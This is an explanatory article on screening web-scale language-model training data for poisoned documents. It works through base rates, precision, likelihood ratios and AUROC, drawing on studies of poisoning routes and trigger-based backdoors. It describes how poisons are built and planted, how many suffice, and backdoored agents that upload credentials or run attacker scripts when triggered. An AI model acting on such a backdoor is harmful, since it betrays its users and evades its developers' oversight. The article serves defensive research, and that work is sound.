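# Base rates in screening web-scale training data for poisoned documents

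## What poison screening is and how its errors are counted

Poison screening means searching a language model's training data for poisons, which are documents planted to change how the trained model behaves. In the simplest form, a program examines each document separately before training begins and decides whether to let it through. Because poisons are very rare, even a program that makes few mistakes can flag many more legitimate documents than poisons. Any evaluation of a screening method therefore has to start with how rare poisons are and how often the method makes mistakes.

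### The corpus and the ways into it

A language model learns by predicting text from a very large collection called its pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages and shares them for free, gathered 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl. Developers combine many such crawls and discard most of the material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full figures. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Filtering by web address, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added academic papers, code and other sources, and sampled from the whole to produce a training mix of 3.87 billion documents. This mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words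 or pieces of words), 76% of them from general web pages.

An outsider can get text into such a corpus without access to the developer's computers by putting it where a crawler will collect it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two early routes. The first uses the fact that some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve whatever they like to the next person who downloads the data. Control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets would have cost $60. The second uses Wikipedia, which releases periodic snapshots and copies its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English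 Wikipedia articles were open to this, before accounting for limits on editing or bans.

Ordinary comment sections give attackers a broader route into training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl. When they replaced those comments with their own text in a simulation, 71.9% of the replacements survived the step that strips a page down to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. The estimate relies on a single filtering pipeline and ignores websites' defences against automated posting, so the true figure for a given developer could be well below it. The study also ruled out advertisements as a route, because their text never reaches the plain-text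 version of the page.

Crawlers also collect hostile text from the live web without anyone breaking into anything. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed crawlers endless mazes of generated pages, or text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026, and one older maze page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. None of this material is the kind that implants a hidden behaviour, and most of it is meant to waste a crawler's time.

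### Poisons, triggers and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made poisoned documents by joining up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, the trigger, and several hundred randomly chosen tokens, in that order. A model that trains on enough of these documents (250 sufficed in their tests) learns to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally the rest of the time. In other experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

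A backdoor is hard to find after training because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it, so the model will pass. Developers therefore have a reason to look for poisoned documents in the data rather than for the backdoor in the model.

A poison can look ordinary and contain no trigger. Graf and colleagues wrote short, ordinary-looking questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these made up 0.1% of the training tokens, small models preferred the favoured company 17 to 20 percentage points more often than models trained without them, although later instruction training removed nearly all of the effect in the largest models tested. Text like this could appear in a comment of a few dozen words at the bottom of a page that someone else wrote in good faith. The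 whole page would then count as one poison, because a screen keeps or drops whole documents.

### A score, a threshold and four outcomes

A document-level detector gives each document a suspicion score and flags every document that scores above a fixed threshold. Corpus builders already score documents this way for a different purpose. The *Olmo 3* team trained a small classifier to score web documents for quality, using chat transcripts and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as poor ones. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested keeps a page only if it scores above the threshold for its topic.

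Quality scores are a poor guide to poison, though, so poison screening needs its own score. Pages carrying the planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2%, a gap that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Zhang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain, a service that deliberately generates faulty text and code, through a public code-filtering pipeline. The pipeline passed 93.6% of this code, compared with 95.0% of real code, even though a manual check found defects in two thirds of the samples.

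Whatever the score measures, lowering the threshold catches more poisoned documents but also flags more legitimate ones, and raising it does the reverse. Useful thresholds lie between the extremes of flagging every document and flagging none.

Every document is either a poison or legitimate, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, which makes four possible outcomes. Take a pool of 10,000 documents that contains 10 poisons, and a detector that flags 90% of poisons and 1% of legitimate documents:

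| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisons | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate documents | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All documents | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Four ratios describe the table. Prevalence is the share of all documents that are poisons, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall (the true-positive rate) is the share of poisons that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it flags, here 1% of 9,990, or 99.9, which the table rounds to 100. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisons, here 9 out of about 109, or 8%. Some researchers report the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall, instead of recall. *CleanBase* (2026), a study of malicious documents in the databases that chatbots search for answers, does this.

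Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table. A researcher can measure recall on a set of known poisons and the false-positive rate on a set of known legitimate documents, without knowing how common poisons are in the real corpus. Precision comes from a column, which includes both kinds of document, so it depends on their proportions in the corpus.

### The formula for precision

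Filling in the same table with letters gives the general rule. Let N be the number of documents, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate.

1. The pool contains N × p poisons, of which the detector flags N × p × r.
2. It contains N × (1 − p) legitimate documents, of which the detector flags N × (1 − p) × f.
3. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together. N appears in every term and cancels.

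The result is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for turning one conditional probability into its opposite:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

In the small example, the numerator is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The second term of the denominator is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, about eleven times as large, so the quotient is 0.083.

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value, with recall still at 90%, would increase precision to 47%. On a test set that was half poisons, the original detector would have a precision of 98.9%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of poisons in the data used to measure it.

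Accuracy ordinarily means the share of documents that a detector judges correctly. The detector in the table judges about 9,899 of 10,000 correctly, so it can be called "99% accurate" even though eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. Nearly all of its correct judgments come from passing legitimate documents, which is easy. A program that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate and would catch no poisons.

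The base-rate fallacy is mistaking a test's accuracy for the chance that a positive result is correct. This leaves out the base rate, which is another name for prevalence.

### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

Computer security researchers encountered the problem in the late 1990s, in software that watches networks for break-ins. Axelsson (1999) set out the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, borrowing the idea from work on rain forecasts and earthquake prediction. A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

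Both papers open with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy. A patient with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

He then imagined a small office with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave, ten records for each. Intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Later he groups the records into tens, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow, since the office then has 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions.

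Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. The officer then gets two true alarms and one false alarm a day, so about 66% of alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, that figure drops to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision falls to 2%. Axelsson remarks that nobody will care by then when the alarm goes off. He concluded that such a system is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and much less by how well it recognises attacks. For the office he described, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 100,000 events.

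That threshold depends on the base rate and on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson calls his assumed base rate subjective, and anyone can replace it and redo the calculation. He also supposed that an officer would stop paying attention once half the alarms were false. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. The formula holds for any detector, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on his assumptions about the office and the officer.

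It was less clear whether real systems could reach such a rate. In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors built around known attack patterns could do so while still catching half or more of the intrusions. By 2000 he could compare the target with published test results. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour gave false alarms at least ten times too often, while a few of the other systems came close to the target. He distrusted some of the good results because the tests had varied the attacks between training and evaluation but kept the harmless background traffic much the same, so a detector could have done well by learning that background. He also wrote that proving the target unreachable would take as much work as showing that it could be met.

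The same calculation applies to a training corpus, with documents in place of events, but the harm from a false alarm may differ. Axelsson's officer wastes time on false alarms and then starts ignoring the alarms. A corpus builder who deletes flagged documents automatically loses legitimate text instead. Axelsson also expected the base rate to keep falling, because faster computers would write more log records while intrusions probably would not increase as quickly. The prevalence of poisoned documents in a training corpus falls in the same way whenever the corpus grows and the number of planted documents does not.

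## Estimating how many poisons a corpus holds and how many must be removed

A developer can't count the poisons in a corpus without finding them, so any figure for their prevalence is an estimate. One way to estimate it is from the number of poisons an attacker needs. If a backdoor requires a fixed number of documents, prevalence falls as corpora grow, but if it requires a fixed share of the corpus, prevalence stays the same and poisoning a large corpus takes many documents. Recent experiments mostly support a fixed number, though that number varies widely between backdoors.

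### Experiments with a fixed number of poisons

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random in each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

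The poisons taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure that is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisons, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model was on its standard budget, yet 250 poisons were enough for both.

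In further tests, the team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisons that taught it to switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisons the model had seen. Packing many poisons into one batch (the group of texts a model learns from in a single step) made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs several separate steps to learn the behaviour. Timing mattered little, as four batches of pure poison implanted the backdoor whether Pythia was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its training.

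The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Between 50 and 90 poisons were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula the researchers fitted to these runs implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisons, though they caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

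These results have limits. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, and the *Olmo 3* training mix is about 23 times larger. Gibberish is also easy to teach. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small simulation, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the language switching almost disappeared. But that training targeted the exact behaviour the poisons had taught, and a developer unaware of the backdoor may not think to do this.

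### Other backdoors need other numbers

Two later studies looked at agents, models that run commands on a computer as well as write text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model so that, whenever the system date was in 2026, it uploaded the user's credentials while also doing the requested work. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor, and their share of the examples had no consistent relationship with success.

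The number of poisons needed was higher, however. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poisons made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. There was also no sharp threshold. At one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to create a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's script. The backdoor survived a full course of clean post-training when poisons made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

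These poisons were roughly 200 tokens each, so 0.1% of the corpus amounted to about half a million documents. In five runs with 250 poisons, the finished agent never produced the command, and in four runs with 2,500, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts. Length explains only part of the gap with the gibberish experiments. Souly's 250 poisons contain 420,000 tokens and 250 of these contain about 50,000, but 2,500 of these contain about half a million and still rarely worked.

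The study by Hu and colleagues does not establish whether the required number stays constant for this backdoor. Nearly all the runs with fewer poisons changed the model and the corpus together, with one seed each. Three runs with 50,000 rare-string poisons finished at 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest, which is too erratic to show a trend. The wording of the poisons clearly mattered. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a fake note on a software change, produced the 92.7% result, while fake chat transcripts showing the same behaviour reached 3.2%. Any required number therefore applies only to a particular way of writing the poison, and a more skilful attacker might lower it.

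*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), a theoretical study, measured how much worse poisoning makes a model at predicting clean text and found that this damage depends on the share of poisoned tokens. The result need not contradict the idea of a fixed number, which concerns a different kind of damage. The damage in the study grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A simple argument suggests that the power should be two. Training leaves the model near a point of minimum error, a little poison moves it away by a distance proportional to the share, and the error rises with the square of that distance. The measured powers were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare, extreme examples in ordinary data.

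Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any trigger worked, so their theory does not test whether a backdoor requires a constant number of poisons. The two findings are compatible because overall quality can depend on the proportion of bad text while a backdoor depends on how many times a particular association appears in training. Developers can't rely on a drop in quality to reveal a backdoor. Even with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, Hu's 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

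### From a number to a prevalence

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, these experiments could not separate the effect of the share of poisons from the effect of their number.

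Measured in tokens, Zhang and colleagues' results roughly agree with Souly's later ones. A poison share of 0.001% was a million tokens, more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 successful poisons. Zhang and colleagues no longer found a clear effect at the lowest share they tested, 0.0001%. That was 100,000 tokens, less than the 168,000 in Souly's 100 poisons that failed. The comparison is only approximate because the poisons had different formats.

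The two assumptions give increasingly different estimates as the corpus grows. In a corpus of one billion documents, an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% must plant a million documents, and one who needs 0.001% must plant 10,000. If 250 are enough at any corpus size, only one document in four million is poisoned. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 4,000, and the tolerable false-positive rate for a detector differs by about as much.

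The same conversion works for real datasets whose sizes are published. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), a study of African American Language in training data, lists the number of documents in C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb, three public corpora built from Common Crawl. The table also includes the *Olmo 3* mix and the billion-document example.

| Corpus | Documents | Prevalence with 250 poisons, per million documents | Prevalence with 1,000 poisons, per million documents |
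|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 | 365 million | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Billion-document example | 1 billion | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| *Olmo 3* mix | 3.87 billion | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The FineWeb document count is doubtful. The dataset had about 15 trillion tokens at its release, which would mean only about 310 tokens per document, a fifth of the average in the *Olmo 3* mix. Hugging Face, which hosts FineWeb, offers the data both as one set and as separate crawls, so adding up every listed part would count each document twice. If that happened, the true number is about 24 billion, and the prevalences in the last row double but remain the lowest in the table.

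Prevalence by tokens can look quite different. The 250 gibberish poisons averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they made up 1.6 of every million tokens in the 13-billion-parameter run and 35 of every million in the standard run of the smallest model. The two measures are related as follows:

token share = document share × (average poison length / average document length)

Documents in the *Olmo 3* mix average about 1,530 tokens, so poisons of 1,680 tokens would make up nearly the same share of documents as of tokens. For Hu's 200-token poisons, the document share would be almost eight times the token share. The gap is wider still for planted comments, because a few dozen hostile words make a whole page count as a poison. For a detector that judges whole documents, the document share is the figure to use in the formula for precision.

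Prevalence also depends on when the screening happens. A filter that discards poisons and legitimate documents at the same rate reduces the number of poisons but leaves their prevalence unchanged. Removing duplicates, however, may raise it. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, this step discarded three quarters of the documents. If an attacker had written every poison differently, all of them could have survived, and their prevalence would have quadrupled.

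### How many planted documents reach the corpus

An attacker on the open web must plant more documents than the backdoor needs, because most never reach the training data. Graf and colleagues' HalfLife method produces the 0.13% estimate for planted comments by multiplying the chances of finding comments on a page, surviving the conversion to plain text and passing the filters. The chance of passing the filters combines pass rates of 28.8% for basic rules (on length, symbols and repetition), 40.4% for language and 47.1% for quality.

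At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to end up with 250 poisons, and about 740,000 to end up with the 1,000 in the billion-document example.

That figure includes pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. For pages with comments, the survival rate through the last two stages is about 4%, so roughly 6,300 successful posts would produce 250 poisons. The attacker would also have to find places to post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, had a form that accepted posts without an account, though spam protection could block some of those posts.

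This estimate and the threshold of 250 also come from different kinds of poison. The 250 documents in Souly's experiments were long stretches of gibberish, while the comments that passed the filters were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Gibberish might fail the quality filter far more often, and a short comment might teach a model far less. The figure of 190,000 therefore has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that an attacker could post enough comments automatically.

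Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using 257 to 310 documents of each kind that had already passed the filters. They split each document into paragraphs of at most 225 words and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Type of poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
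|---|---|---:|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Favouring one company or product over another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the artificial-looking text but left most of the plain false claims. The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but usually without the trigger needed to make them a backdoor. At these rates, for 250 poisons to survive rewriting, an attacker would need to start with about 21,000 if they were gibberish or about 380 if they were false claims. This protection works only if the developer discards the original pages, since any left in the mix still contain their poisons. The test also did not include Hu's prose documents, which look natural but work only if an exact command survives.

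### The recall a screen needs

The number of poisons that reach the corpus determines how many a detector has to catch. Let K be the number of poisons for one backdoor in the screened pool, and k the largest number that may safely remain. A detector with recall r misses (1 − r) × K of them on average. Keeping this at or below k gives the target:

r ≥ 1 − k/K

If 100 poisons may remain, as Souly's failed attacks might suggest, recall must be at least 60% when K is 250, 90% when K is 1,000 and 99% when K is 10,000. In the billion-document example, a detector with 90% recall catches 900 of the 1,000 poisons and leaves exactly 100. The target changes considerably with a stricter or looser limit:

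| Poisons in the pool (K) | At most 10 may remain | At most 100 may remain | At most 700 may remain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 96% | 60% | No screening needed |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

All three limits have some experimental basis, but none is safe in general. The limit of 700 fits the credential-stealing agent, which never learned its backdoor from fewer than 750 examples. The limit of 10 reflects GPT-3.5 Turbo, which needed only 20 poisons to learn language switching when Souly and colleagues used their highest learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model. It needed 90 at their lowest rate. Both cases come from fine-tuning, and nobody knows how closely pretraining on trillions of tokens would match them.

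The figure of 100 comes from pretraining, but with only one kind of poison and one gibberish backdoor. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. They also defined failure by a perplexity cut-off, so 100 poisons may still have had some effect on the model. A different trigger, better-written poisons or a different training recipe could each make 100 documents enough.

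The number of missed poisons also varies by chance. If K is 1,000 and each poison independently has a 90% chance of being caught, a screening misses 100 on average, but it misses more than 100 almost half the time. Raising recall to about 92% would make missing more than 100 rare. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because one attacker's poisons tend to resemble one another. If ten kinds of poison are equally common, a detector that catches all of nine kinds and none of the tenth has an average recall of 90%, but it catches nothing from an attacker who uses the tenth kind.

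The developer also does not know K. Attackers have no reason to disclose how many documents they plant, and even they cannot predict exactly how many will survive the crawl and the filters. Knowing the total number of poisons in the corpus would not be enough to set the target, because the limit applies to each backdoor separately. If ten unrelated attackers each contributed 100 poisons, they might implant nothing, but 1,000 poisons from one attacker would be four times what the gibberish backdoor needed.

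An attacker who expects screening can also plant more poisons. To have 250 left after a detector with 90% recall, an attacker needs 2,500 in the pool, and with 99% recall, 25,000. By the HalfLife estimate, the attacker would have to attempt about 1.9 million or 19 million random pages, respectively, instead of 190,000. Higher recall therefore makes the attack more work, but a developer can guarantee protection only by assuming an upper limit on K.

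## Calculating the false-positive rate the detector needs

In the billion-document example, a detector with 90% recall catches 900 of the 1,000 poisons. The number of legitimate documents it also flags depends on its false-positive rate. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a detector for poisoned documents in the databases that chatbots search, acknowledges that false alerts outnumber true ones when poisoning is rare, unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. By the precision formula, the detector can flag only nine in every ten million legitimate documents if half its flags in the example are to be correct.

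### Solving the formula

Let P be the precision the developer wants, with p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate as before.

1. The formula for precision is P = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).
2. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives P × pr + P × (1 − p)f = pr.
3. Moving the first term to the right gives P × (1 − p)f = pr × (1 − P).
4. Dividing by P × (1 − p) leaves f alone:

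f = r × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P

For a precision of 50%, the last factor, (1 − precision)/precision, is 1. If one document per million is poisoned and the detector has 90% recall, the false-positive rate f is 0.9 × 1/999,999, or about 9 in 10 million.

Counting documents gives the same answer with less algebra. The detector catches 900 poisoned documents, so it can flag at most 900 legitimate ones at 50% precision, or 100 at 90% precision. Dividing either number by the 999,999,000 legitimate documents in the corpus gives the maximum false-positive rate for that precision.

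| Precision wanted | False flags allowed | False-positive rate needed |
|---:|---:|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 900 | 9 in 10 million |
| 10% | 8,100 | 8 in a million |
| 1% | 89,100 | 9 in 100,000 |

For a given precision, the number of false flags allowed depends on how many poisons the detector catches, not on the size of the corpus. If FineWeb's 48.6 billion documents contained 1,000 poisons, a detector with 90% recall could flag only 900 legitimate documents if it were to keep 50% precision. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 2 in 100 million. Axelsson similarly advised judging false alarms in intrusion detection against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of false alarms that could possibly occur.

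A false-positive rate of 1% would flag 10 million legitimate documents along with the 900 poisoned ones, so about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. At 0.1%, the detector would flag 1 million legitimate documents, and about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Both false-positive rates are far higher than any in the table, even the one for 1% precision.

### The requirement as a likelihood ratio

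Odds make the calculation simpler. The odds that a document is a poison are the number of poisons divided by the number of legitimate documents, which in the example is 1 to 999,999. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

A flagged document is as likely poisoned as not when the odds after the flag are 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 999,999. The detector must therefore flag poisoned documents at about a million times the rate at which it flags legitimate ones. A precision of 90% requires a ratio of about 9 million, and a precision of 1% requires about 10,000. The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a ratio of 90.

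These ratios are easier to compare in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by 1,048,576, so raising the odds that a document is poisoned from about one in a million to even takes about 20 bits. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 supplies 6.5 bits. The detector would need another 13.5 bits, roughly twice what it supplies now.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same rule to tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime before trial. If 3% of defendants are arrested for one, a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates from published evidence that current tools reach only 2 to 6. At a prevalence of 1%, the required ratio is 99. For poisoned documents at a prevalence of one in a million, the required ratio is about 10,000 times higher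 than that, because the odds before the flag are about 10,000 times lower.

Rescaling the scores can't close such a gap. A developer might convert raw suspicion scores into estimated probabilities, so that 20% of documents with a score of 0.2 are poisons. Pollanen proved that any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at every matching threshold, because the same documents still score above it. The new scores may be easier to interpret, but a better ratio requires information that separates poisons from legitimate documents more sharply.

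### Rarer poisons

If only one document in 100 million is poisoned, every rate in the table must be 100 times lower. A billion documents would then contain ten poisoned ones, and the detector would catch nine. To reach 50% precision, it could raise only nine false flags in the whole corpus, and to reach 90%, only one. The likelihood ratio needed for even odds would rise to 100 million, or 26.6 bits. A prevalence of one in 100 million is close to what 250 poisoned documents would represent in FineWeb if its true size is 24 billion documents.

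A detector that meets the 50% precision target when one document in a million is poisoned would have a precision of only 1% when one in 100 million is. A flag still multiplies the odds that a document is poisoned by a million, but those odds start 100 times lower. In a billion documents, the detector would catch nine of the ten poisoned documents and flag 900 legitimate ones.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with real data. Their program searched stock-index futures prices for sudden moves as signs of scheduled economic announcements, and they checked its detections against official calendars. On dates when the US Federal Reserve was due to make a statement, every detection was correct. On the first Friday of each month, 91% of detections were correct, and 82% of these dates had an announcement. In a third set of dates, where only about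 one in ten had an announcement, precision was 18%, far below the average of about 95% for the first two sets. The formula, using the third set's prevalence and recall, predicted 17.7%.

The same problem arises in building text corpora, at prevalences much closer to those of poisons. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner et al., 2020) gives the example of a program that looks for pages in a rare language. The program has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in that language. It finds 9,900 of them but also accepts 10 million pages in other languages, so its precision is about 0.1%.

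The researchers' real crawls were also inaccurate. When people checked samples of the text collected for 17 languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. A stronger classifier raised the median to 71.2%. The rarity of the languages was only one cause of the errors. Web text also differed from the clean text the researchers had used to train and test their programs.

### How far apart the scores must be

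Whether any threshold can meet these targets depends on how much the scores of poisons and legitimate documents overlap. Researchers often summarise the overlap with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate document.

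An AUROC of 0.99 sounds very good. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proposed calling anything above that value "nearly perfect". To see what it means for poison screening, suppose that the scores of each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that both curves have the same spread. Only the distance between their averages then matters. If that distance is d standard deviations, then

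AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The calculation for a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has three steps:

1. Φ(2.326) is 0.99, so d is 2.326 × √2, or 3.29 standard deviations.
2. Only one in a million values in a normal distribution lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the threshold must therefore be that far above the average legitimate score.
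3. The average poison scores 3.29, which is 1.46 standard deviations below the threshold. About 7% of poisons score high enough to cross it.

In the billion-document example, this detector would catch 72 of the 1,000 poisons and flag 1,000 legitimate documents, so about 93% of its flags would still be false. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of poisons would raise the false-positive rate to 2.2%, or 22 million legitimate documents. Raising the threshold until half the flags were correct would leave about ten poisons and ten legitimate documents flagged.

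The next table repeats the calculation for other values of AUROC, under the same assumption.

| AUROC | Separation in standard deviations | Poisons caught, out of 1,000, at a false-positive rate of one in a million | Legitimate documents flagged, out of a billion, at 90% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.92 | 1.99 | 3 | 240 million |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 72 | 22 million |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 351 | 1 million |
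| 0.9999 | 5.26 | 694 | 35,000 |
| 0.99999 | 6.03 | 899 | 1,000 |

Catching 90% of poisoned documents at a false-positive rate of one in a million requires a separation of about 6.0 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.99999. At that separation, slightly more than half the flagged documents are still false positives. Reaching 50% precision requires a separation of 6.06.

Under this assumption, detecting much rarer poisons requires only a modest further increase in separation. At one poison per 100 million documents, reaching 90% recall and 50% precision requires a separation of 6.9. This is because a normal distribution thins out very quickly far from its average, so raising the threshold slightly removes most of the remaining false flags, though real scores may not thin out this way.

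A medical competition provides one check on the model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams competed to find early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. At 90% recall, its precision was 32% on the full test set, where about one image in eight showed such signs. Precision fell to 3.5% when the researchers resampled the images so that normal ones outnumbered the others by 100 to 1.

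The 32% figure implies a false-positive rate of about 27%, while the normal-distribution model predicts 24% for the same AUROC and recall. The model is therefore fairly accurate for this system at that threshold. But that threshold flags about a quarter of all normal images, so it lies near the middle of their scores. The competition had 23,176 normal test images, too few to show whether the model would still hold at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

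### Why AUROC says little about extreme thresholds

Without an assumption about how the scores are distributed, AUROC hardly limits the share of poisoned documents a detector catches at such low false-positive rates. AUROC is the area under the curve over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and rates below one in a million make up only a millionth of that range. A detector that catches no poisoned documents until its false-positive rate reaches one in a million, then catches them all, has an AUROC of 0.999999. That is higher than any in the table, but the detector catches nothing at stricter thresholds.

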